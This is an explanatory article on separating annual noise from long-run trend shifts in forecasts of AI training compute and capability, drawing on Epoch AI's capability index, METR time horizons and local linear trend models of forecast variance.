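# Separating long-run trend shifts from annual noise in forecasts of AI capability and compute

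## Why a bad year and a changed trend need different treatment

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence extend a historical trend, such as growth in the computing power used to train a model, to get a central estimate. A useful forecast also includes a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. The right width for that range depends on the kind of surprise ahead. A single year can be unusually slow or fast without any change in the long-run pace, or the long-run pace itself can change. Both cause similar errors in a one-year forecast, but over ten years a changed pace causes a much larger error, so a forecaster who treats them the same way will misjudge the uncertainty at either short or long range.

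### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Computing power and some measures of AI ability multiply by some factor each year. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Engineers have long plotted Moore's law this way, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did the same for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester fibre. A convenient unit for AI is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Growth of 5 times a year is about 0.7 OOM a year, which adds up to about 7 OOM, or a factor of ten million, over ten years.

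Most of the evidence comes from three series. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since late 2024, so forecasters use the index without taking logarithms.

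METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. Because the horizon has grown exponentially, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses its logarithm. All of these measures are imperfect, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

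### Noise, shocks and shifts

Annual noise is year-to-year variation that leaves the growth rate unchanged. Some of it is transitory, meaning that an error in one observation does not carry over to the next. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because METR had changed its set of tasks and because repeated runs vary. The model itself had not changed. The revision amounts to 0.19 OOM, about a third of a year's progress at METR's estimated long-run pace, but an error in measuring GPT-5 does not affect the ability of its successor.

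A growth shock is an unusually good or bad year that permanently changes the level but not the trend growth rate. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but Epoch AI describes the gains as coming in spurts, with almost none through mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling as Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. Buyers keep the better chips, so the gain lasts, but it is no reason to expect another doubling the following year.

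A trend shift is a lasting change in the growth rate. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that compute growth among the ten largest models slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year. An earlier fit to data up to June 2020 had put growth at 6.9 times a year. Some shifts are foreseeable. The length of training runs has been growing about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the longest sensible duration, around nine months, by about 2027. Compute growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster.

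The 2018 case also shows how easily noise can affect an estimate of the trend. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems trained with an exceptional amount of compute. Including them lowers the estimated growth rate after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of eleven over ten years.

Whether a period of fast growth is a temporary shock or a lasting shift in trend matters more as time passes. *METR time horizons* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a case in which models' time horizons double every three and a half months for two years, then return to the older seven-month doubling. Horizons would end up about 10 times longer than if the doubling time had stayed at seven months, and that ratio would then stay constant. If the faster doubling continued instead, the first two years would look the same, but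 the ratio would reach about 100 after four years and keep growing.

A single year of data rarely shows whether a trend has changed. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. (*The Epoch Brief* (2026) later described GPT-4's stay at the top as a record run.) Someone looking at those two scores in early 2024 could have concluded that GPT-4 was a lucky jump, that 2023 was a slow year, or that progress had stalled for good. Even the size of the gain was uncertain, since GPT-4's 90% interval ran from 120.8 to 130.1. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7.

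### The same one-year forecast, two ten-year forecasts

Suppose that training compute grows by 0.7 OOM in a typical year, and that yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM. There is about a two-in-three chance that compute will grow by a factor of 3.2 to 8 next year. How uncertain is the total growth over ten years?

If each year's growth is an independent draw with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, good years partly cancel bad ones. The variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of years. Over ten years it is 0.2 times the square root of 10, or about 0.63 OOM, which is a factor of about 4. If the 0.2 instead reflects ignorance of a single rate that holds for all ten years, the errors don't cancel. A forecaster whose rate is 0.2 OOM too low in the first year is too low by the same amount in every year, so the ten-year standard deviation is 2.0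 OOM, a factor of 100.

| Years ahead | Independent yearly draws (OOM) | One unknown rate (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.00 |

The one-year forecasts are identical, so checking them on their own cannot show which column applies. Choosing the wrong column leads to large errors. With normally distributed errors, a forecaster who assumes independent years when one unknown rate governs all ten will publish a 90% interval that contains the outcome only about 40% of the time. A forecaster who instead starts from the correct ten-year standard deviation of 2.0 OOM, but spreads it over independent years, gets 0.63 OOM for a single year, which is three times too wide.

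Real series lie between these extremes, and even a small uncertainty about the growth rate matters over a long forecast. Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year for training compute corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 OOM. With independent yearly noise of 0.2 OOM, this uncertainty barely affects a one-year forecast, raising the combined figure only to 0.21. Over ten years it contributes 0.54 OOM against 0.63 from the noise, or about 40% of the total variance. That interval covers only the average rate since 2020. The chance that the rate will change again adds further uncertainty, and one way to include it is the local linear trend model, in which both the level and the growth rate change randomly.

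### Why the usual straight line is too confident

The default method is to plot the logarithms against time, fit a straight line by least squares and extend it. Farmer and Lafond describe this as the typical treatment of Moore's law. It assumes that each observation equals the line plus an error independent of the errors in other years. All noise is therefore transitory, and the model includes neither growth shocks nor trend shifts. After a bad year, the forecaster expects the next observation to be back on the line, and the uncertainty ten years ahead consists of one year's error plus some doubt about where the line runs.

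Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift, in which next year's value is this year's value plus the growth rate plus a shock. Each shock carries over into every later year, so forecast errors grow with the horizon even when the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly. Any error in the estimated growth rate adds to this, multiplied by the number of years ahead. On average, this model forecast the technologies they studied more accurately than the straight line did, especially over short horizons.

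The two approaches can produce the same trend estimate but different forecast uncertainty. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, fits both to the number of international visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. Estimated growth is 0.17 million visitors a year in both cases, but its standard error is 0.009 million around a fixed line and 0.039 million when shocks accumulate. The prediction intervals are also much wider when shocks accumulate, even though the fixed-line model lets errors persist for a few years instead of treating them as independent.

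The ECI is a current AI example. Epoch AI fits a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, and it rises at 14 points a year. The line's 90% interval is 8 points wide in June 2026, where the fit ends, and 10 points wide in January 2027. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index so that the interval also reflects errors in the scores. If the line holds, this looks like a reasonable range to measure the next record-setting model against. But the interval leaves out the possibility that the slope will change, as it already has once. The line for earlier, non-reasoning models rises at about 6 points a year, and its interval reached only about 5 points either side where that fit ended. Extended to June 2026, that line gives about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

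Intervals that are too narrow are an old problem in forecasting. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, attributed this to models forecasting new data less accurately than their fit to old data would suggest. Farmer and Lafond found several trend shifts in their cost data but judged them neither large enough nor common enough to defeat forecasting. This is evidence from many technologies against worrying too much about trend shifts, but a good part of it concerns industrial chemicals whose costs fell by 5 or 10% a year. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest yearly noise, which is a reason to expect AI series to be harder to forecast.

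### A forecast caught between two rates

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a forecast that proved too low. In mid-January 2026, the best model measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress looked faster, but it was unclear whether this was a new trend, so the author raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

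Two weeks later METR published revised figures, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from the 320-minute time horizon that METR now gave Opus 4.5, a year of growth leads to about 19 hours if the doubling time is 196 days and about 93 hours if it is 89 days. The forecast's range was sensible for growth close to the older rate, but it left too little room for the newer one.

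In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the author decided that 24 hours had been much too low and that more than 100 was more likely. The measurement alone could not have justified this change, since its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and agents elsewhere were finishing well-specified projects that would take people weeks.

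### Which decisions depend on which horizon

Choosing safeguards for the next release, or tests hard enough to measure it, requires a forecast months ahead. Annual noise, including measurement error, dominates forecasts over that period. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, so anyone planning evaluations needs to know how likely the next model is to exceed 16 hours.

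Much of the policy advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), is for decisions of this kind. The report recommends basing safety and security measures on observed capabilities and setting concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. It also says that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. These capability triggers need a good estimate of transitory noise, or a single measurement that overstates capability will set them off.

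Investment in computing requires longer-range forecasts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at two years the columns of the table have begun to diverge (0.28 against 0.40 OOM). Long-range contingency plans and estimates of when AI will reach a distant milestone depend mostly on the growth rate and whether it will last.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such estimates can move. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Partly because of this, all of the forecasters came to expect that, in 2027, there would be an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before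 2029. If the new pace lasts, a milestone six years away at the old pace is about 2 to 4.6 years away, depending on where in METR's range the true rate falls.

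## Preparing the data and measuring its noise

Before estimating how fast a series grows, a forecaster has to decide which models to include and how to score them. Either decision can make the growth rate appear to change when AI is improving at a steady pace. Training compute is easier to compare across models, because a doubling in the number of operations means the same thing at any size. Capability scores are harder to compare because they depend on the tests, the other models in the dataset and the statistical method used to combine the results.

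### Which models count as the frontier

To study whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI prepared each of its series in four ways.

| Series | What it contains | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | Each model that beat all earlier ones on release | Favours lucky measurements; busy periods dominate the fit |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Depends on how companies name models; omits other developers |
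| Daily maximum | The best score so far, for every day | Goes stale between releases |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next | Uses the next record before anyone could have known it |

Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four, but the four don't always agree. Suppose that the best achievable score rises by exactly 14 points a year, and that developers switch from releasing one model a year to one a month. The daily maximum is on average 7 points below the best achievable score with yearly releases, and about 0.6 points below it with monthly releases. The change in release schedule alone therefore makes the average daily maximum rise by 20.4 points in the year of the switch, 46% more than the usual 14. The following year it rises by 14 again.

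Release schedules have changed in this direction. No model beat GPT-4 on the ECI for almost a year after March 2023, whereas four models set records between February and June 2026. Interpolating between records removes the artefact, but it puts information from the future into a backtest. It also creates hundreds of daily values from a handful of releases, so the real sample size is still the number of releases.

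The choice of model variant can matter just as much. In Epoch AI's data, scores rose about 12 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Ending the series with GPT-5.5 Pro, the higher-end version released the same day, raises the rate to 16.5 points a year.

Selecting record-setting models favours those whose scores err upwards, because a model needs only a higher *measured* score to count as a record. If ten equally capable models each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of their scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With two models, it will be only 0.8 points too high. A constant bias would not change the growth rate, but this bias increases with the number of models near the frontier, which adds a little apparent progress. Going from two models to ten adds about 1.5 points, or five weeks of progress at the recent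 pace.

### How noisy the capabilities index is

An error of 1.5 points is realistic. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, twelve reasoning models in turn set a record, with a median improvement of 2.2 points. The median 90% interval was 4.7 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4. Some improvements were much smaller, such as o3-pro's 0.45 points over o3 and GPT-5 Pro's 0.29 over GPT-5. Ranking models this close together from these scores is only slightly better than chance.

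Short-run growth rates are therefore imprecise. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval implies a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If two models released three months apart each have an independent error of that size, the measured gain between them has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with an expected gain of 3.5 points. As a yearly rate, the expected gain is 14 points, with a standard deviation of 10.

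Where does the error come from? Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with ability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ as

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

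Scores also scatter around the curve, with a standard deviation of $2\sigma\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\sigma$ is the benchmark's noise level. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate error in ability from a single score:

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

With a noise level of 0.1 and ARC-AGI's slope, the error is 1.9 points for a model that scores 50% and 9.6 points for one that scores 99%. Frontier models often score near the maximum on existing tests, so their abilities are hard to measure precisely until someone writes harder ones.

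The intervals also widen with distance from the two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty by construction. The interval for GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5 on the scale, is 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 9.3 for GPT-4. A trend model should therefore not assume equal measurement error across the scale.

The errors are also not independent. If the fit stretches the scale above GPT-5 by 10%, every later model scores too high, by an amount that increases with the model's ability, and the estimated growth rate since GPT-5 is also 10% too high. A forecaster who treats each interval as separate transitory noise will miss this shared error, because it accumulates along the series just as a trend shift would.

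### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026 the index moved to a Bayesian model, which estimates probability distributions for all abilities, difficulties and slopes together. According to Álvarez and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. An AI model's published score is now the mean of its distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. An AI model qualifies if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it then keeps all its benchmark scores, including perfect ones.

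Epoch AI models the scatter with a distribution that excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1, so the method replaces them with 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that results depend on this step. They might, because on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, inverting the curve puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty if it scores 0.999, but 22 points above if it scores 0.99. The real effect on the index is smaller, since the index also depends on the model's other scores and near-perfect scores carry little weight. But strong new models get the most perfect scores, so the choice of replacement values matters most at the end of the series, where a recent trend shift would appear.

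Appending new scores to an old download after the method changes can also distort the trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in data from before the revision, and Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Together, the two scores imply growth of about 27 points a year, roughly twice the earlier trend. Some of this acceleration may be real, since Epoch AI also put the new score above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The rest could come from the revision, and only a complete series calculated with one method can separate the two effects. Smaller changes happen all the time because each refit uses all the data together, so a model's score can move even when nobody has retested it.

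### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons have larger errors at the top of their range. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.29 OOM, or half a year of progress at the long-run pace. Claude Fable 5's standard deviation on the ECI is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress.

A horizon also depends on an assumption about how task length relates to difficulty. METR paid software engineers to attempt its tasks, usually about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate. For each AI, METR then fitted a curve in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, and took the 50% horizon from that curve.

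Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the straight-line assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that never falls as tasks get longer. A fuller version of their model also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, partly shared with similar tasks, and allows repeated runs to be correlated. The correlation is strong, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs being all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Repeated runs of an AI on the same task therefore provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

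Their main finding is that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises close to linearly elsewhere. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

To test whether the curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it with some families of similar tasks left out, then predicted results on the omitted tasks. Both versions of the curve had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and some of these AIs' horizon estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the curve mainly changes estimates in the middle of the record.

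On the corrected scale, an AI lineage that gained ability steadily would therefore rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then appear to slow down. METR's published chart mostly avoids this because of its straight-line assumption. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly, without converting it to minutes, a simple rescaling matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. The published series is therefore better understood as a measure of ability labeled in approximate minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute its exponential growth.

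### Extending a series that has ended

METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, probably because the tasks had become too short. The longest take people about 30 hours, and METR already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If an AI succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

Longer tasks would be the obvious remedy, but Nguyen and Fithian expect them to be difficult to create. They also see no reason why the relation between a task's length and its difficulty should stay close to linear beyond a day. Horizons would jump if difficulty again barely rose with length over some range, and would stall if it rose steeply.

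Converting another index takes less work. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, does this for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It starts from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic published the scores only as a chart, so the consultant read the values off the plot, which adds some error before the conversion.

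The conversion rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *FAQ* put a doubling of the time horizon at roughly 5 ECI points when the index launched. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 days, close to METR's estimate of 131 days since 2023. But METR's estimate since 2024 was 89 days, which at the same ECI growth implies 3.4 points per doubling. For a model 10 points above the last one measured, the first rate gives a horizon 4 times as long and the second gives one 7.6 times as long. Converted horizons need intervals wide enough to cover this difference. They also can't confirm a trend shift seen in the ECI, since they are the same data in different units.

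Forecasters who care more about the trend in AI ability than about expressing that ability in minutes could drop human completion times. To place old and new AIs on one ability scale, they would need to test both on a set of harder tasks.

### Joining versions and sources

Even within METR's series, a change of version can look like a change of trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. If the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected, and a plot of new against old log horizons would have a slope of 1. Costa estimated a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. In a series that switched from the old version to the new one partway, the growth rate would appear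 about 20% higher after the switch.

The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one of the seven systems is left out, but Costa calculates that a comparison this small would reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. The regression also ignores measurement error in the old horizons. If that error is independent of the error in the new horizons, it makes the slope look too shallow. Because the size of the distortion is uncertain, it is safest to use the 1.1 estimate for every model that has one.

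Combining capability data with compute data is harder still. Costa assembled records for 62 systems up to August 2026, selected for the analysis rather than as a complete list. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate. A regression of capability on compute could therefore use only seven systems, all of them closed and clustered in time.

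The 71 quantitative results in the audit are also not all independent. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of them, and those 52 share tasks and fitting choices, so a flaw in the tasks could affect many of them in the same direction.

### Does a point on the scale mean anything?

Even if the versions match and the errors are known, one can still argue that a bend in a capability series has no definite meaning, because capability has no natural unit. Test results can show that one model is better than another across most tasks, but not that the gap between them is twice as large as some other gap. Any transformation of the scores that keeps the models in the same order fits this evidence equally well, and many such transformations turn a straight line into a curve or the reverse.

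The spacing between ECI scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different shape would give different spacing. Benchmark designers also write new tests to separate current models, which could stretch the recent part of the scale. If METR's longer tasks also separate models more sharply than its short ones, test design could make both series appear to shift trend at the same time.

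The ECI frontier rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen 14 points a year since. This best-known bend is easy to remove by rescaling, because the whole record becomes straight if each point below the bend counts as 2.3 points. Epoch AI instead holds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale and that a steeper slope means faster progress, though it grants that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

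Costa gives a small example of how much the choice of scale can matter. Six systems took both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Measured in log-odds, differences between systems are about the same size on the two tests (a slope of 0.98). On MMLU-Pro, the differences are about 1.3 times as large in raw percentages and about twice as large in logarithms of the scores.

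I think the objection succeeds against claims about how fast "true" capability is growing.

It is less of a problem for forecasting, which needs a scale that predicts well, but not necessarily a true one. Rescaling scores after the fact can straighten the past trend, but it doesn't determine how far apart scores above the current record should be, so it produces no forecast. The old ECI line, extended to June 2026, was about 18 points too low, and changing the units later doesn't undo that miss. A claim of a trend shift therefore applies to a specific scale, and forecasters can choose between scales by how well past growth on each one predicted later growth.

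If progress before late 2024 looked slow only because that part of the scale is compressed, other models should also have moved through it slowly. In Epoch AI's data, the best open-weight model rose from 125.3 (Qwen2-72B, June 2024) to 133.1 (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) in under seven months. The overall frontier took a year and a half to rise from GPT-4's 126.2 to above 133. Followers can copy methods that leaders had to invent, so this doesn't refute the compressed-scale explanation, but it makes compression less likely to be the only cause of the slow progress.

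### Checks before fitting a trend

- Take every score from one download and one version, and keep a copy. If the method changes, replace the whole history. Where that is impossible, estimate the link from models scored both ways and carry its uncertainty into the forecast.
- Write down the rule for including models, and their variants, before plotting anything. Then build the series under a second rule and see whether the bend survives.
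- Give each observation its own measurement error. Dividing the width of a 90% interval by 3.29 gives an approximate standard deviation. If the full set of Bayesian draws is available, fit the trend to each draw, which preserves the errors that models share.
- Refit the index without near-perfect scores, or with a different cap on them, and check how far the newest models move.
- Simulate histories with a constant growth rate, using the real release dates and error sizes, and put them through the same frontier rule and the same test for a trend shift. A test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate should find a shift in about 5% of them. If it finds many more, the preparation of the data is creating shifts.

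## Choosing a model of how the growth rate changes

The width of a long-range forecast depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes about future changes in the growth rate. The rate could stay fixed, drift a little every year, fluctuate around a long-run average, or hold steady for years and then jump. A short record often fits all four assumptions, even though their ten-year intervals can differ in width by a factor of two or three.

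### The local linear trend model

The usual starting point is the local linear trend model, because it gives each kind of surprise its own term. With one time step per year, and the series in logarithms, it has three equations:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + g_t + \eta_t$$

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \zeta_t$$

The observation $y_t$ is the true level $\mu_t$ plus transitory noise $\varepsilon_t$. Next year's level is this year's level plus the growth rate $g_t$ plus a growth shock $\eta_t$. Next year's growth rate is this year's growth rate plus a random change $\zeta_t$, called drift. The three errors average zero, follow normal distributions and are independent of each other and from year to year. Their variances are $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, $\sigma_\eta^2$ and $\sigma_\zeta^2$, and the last of these is the drift variance. (The name "random walk with drift" uses the word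 differently: there, the drift is the growth rate itself.)

Suppose there is a surprise of 0.3 OOM this year. If it is transitory noise, it raises only this year's observation. If it is a growth shock, the level is 0.3 OOM higher in every later year. If it is drift, the level is 0.3 OOM higher after one year at the new growth rate, 0.6 after two and 3.0 after ten.

Setting some of the variances to zero gives simpler models, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table D1 Some of the Principal Models in the Structural Framework* (2011) classifies as shown below. The last column gives the variance that future surprises add to a forecast $h$ years ahead.

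| Model | Transitory noise | Growth shocks | Drift | Variance from future surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Yes | No | No | Constant |
| Random walk with fixed growth rate | No | Yes | No | Proportional to $h$ |
| Local level with fixed growth rate | Yes | Yes | No | Constant plus a term in $h$ |
| Smooth trend | Yes | No | Yes | Roughly $h^3$ at long range |
| Local linear trend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly $h^3$ at long range |

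Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs is the random walk with a fixed growth rate.

### Forecast variance *h* years ahead

Applying the equations repeatedly from the current year $T$ gives the forecast variance. After two years the level is $\mu_T + 2g_T + \eta_T + \eta_{T+1} + \zeta_T$. After $h$ years the observation is

$$y_{T+h} = \mu_T + h g_T + \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\eta_{T+i} + \sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(h-j)\,\zeta_{T+j-1} + \varepsilon_{T+h}$$

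Each growth shock appears once. The earliest change in the growth rate appears $h-1$ times, because the level has $h-1$ years in which to grow at the new rate. The next change appears $h-2$ times, and so on down to one. Since variances scale with the square of these multipliers, the drift variance is multiplied by $1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + (h-1)^2$, which equals $(h-1)h(2h-1)/6$. The full variance is

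$$V(h) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + P_\mu + 2hC + h^2P_g + h\sigma_\eta^2 + \frac{(h-1)h(2h-1)}{6}\,\sigma_\zeta^2$$

Here $P_\mu$ and $P_g$ are the variances of the errors in today's estimated level and growth rate, and $C$ is the covariance between those errors. Doubling the horizon leaves the transitory noise unchanged, doubles the growth-shock term, quadruples the term for error in today's growth rate, and multiplies the drift term by at least eight.

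Transitory noise soon stops mattering to a forecast as the horizon grows. *Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2022) derives a general version of this result, in which only the long-run component affects the forecast distribution when the horizon is a fixed fraction of a long record. Ten-year AI forecasts are an extreme case because the horizon is longer than the record of compute growth since 2020.

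The covariance matters because a noisy final observation can affect both estimates. If the newest model's score is too high by chance, the fitted level is too high and the fitted growth rate probably is too, so the errors reinforce each other as the forecast reaches further ahead. For a straight line fitted to many evenly spaced points, the correlation between the error in the slope and the error in the line's final level is about 0.87. If the correlation is only 0.5, and the standard errors are 0.1 OOM for the level and 0.05 OOM per year for the growth rate, the covariance adds 0.05 OOM² to the variance of a ten-year forecast. That is small if the growth rate drifts much, but it matters if the forecaster assumes a fixed rate.

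Forecasting software often uses a shortcut called Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing. Each year, the forecaster compares the one-year forecast with the outcome, then adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the error to the estimated level and a fraction $\beta$ to the estimated growth rate. *Forecasting with ETS models*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, gives the forecast variance as

$$\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\left\{\alpha^2+\alpha\beta h+\tfrac{1}{6}\beta^2h(2h-1)\right\}\right]$$

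where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the one-year error. The drift multiplier reappears in the last term. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* writes the same quantity as a sum over the intervening steps.

The fraction $\beta$ is easier to interpret than a drift variance. With $\alpha=1$, a one-year standard deviation of 0.2 OOM and $\beta=0$, the ten-year standard deviation is 0.63 OOM, the same as for independent yearly draws. If a tenth of each surprise changes the growth rate permanently ($\beta=0.1$), the ten-year standard deviation rises to 0.93 OOM. This formula treats the starting level and growth rate as known, which is reasonable after a long record. With only six or seven yearly observations, the estimated starting growth rate can be far from the true one, so the forecast variance should also include the $h^2P_g$ term.

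### An example for training compute

Suppose growth shocks in training compute have a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM, and the growth rate changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.08 OOM a year. The standard error of today's growth rate is 0.05 OOM a year, about what Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x growth a year implies. Assume also that there is no transitory noise, so the forecaster knows the current level exactly and the covariance between the errors in the level and the growth rate is zero.

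| Years ahead | Growth shocks (OOM²) | Today's rate (OOM²) | Drift (OOM²) | Total standard deviation (OOM) | Growth shocks alone (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.063 | 0.192 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 1.824 | 1.52 | 0.47 |

Growth shocks account for 90% of the variance in a forecast for next year, and drift accounts for none. The two contribute equally at four years, and by ten years drift accounts for 79%. A forecast that included only growth shocks would have almost the right 90% interval for next year, but its 90% interval for ten years ahead would contain the outcome about 39% of the time.

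With central growth of 0.7 OOM a year, the full model's 90% interval for total growth over ten years runs from about 4.5 to 9.5 OOM, a factor of roughly 300 either side of the central estimate of 7 OOM.

One way to check the model is to look at the growth rates it allows. In the tenth year, the 90% range for the growth rate is 0.30 to 1.10 OOM per year, or growth of 2 to nearly 13 times a year. Someone who finds that range absurd should choose a smaller drift variance, or a model that pulls the growth rate back towards an average.

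Past compute growth gives some support for drift of this size. Independent changes of 0.08 OOM a year add up to a standard deviation of 0.21 over seven years. Compute growth slowed by 0.22 around 2018, and a shift like that every seven years or so would be unremarkable under the model. However, a single episode is weak evidence for estimating a drift variance.

### Evidence from other forecasts

*Trend stability and structural change* (Inder and Snyder, 1997) tested whether growth rates drift enough in practice to make the extra term worthwhile. It compared Holt's method with a version that kept the growth rate constant, using 51 business and economic series from a well-known forecasting competition. In many of the series, Holt's method fit best when the growth rate did not adapt at all, so the two versions gave the same forecasts.

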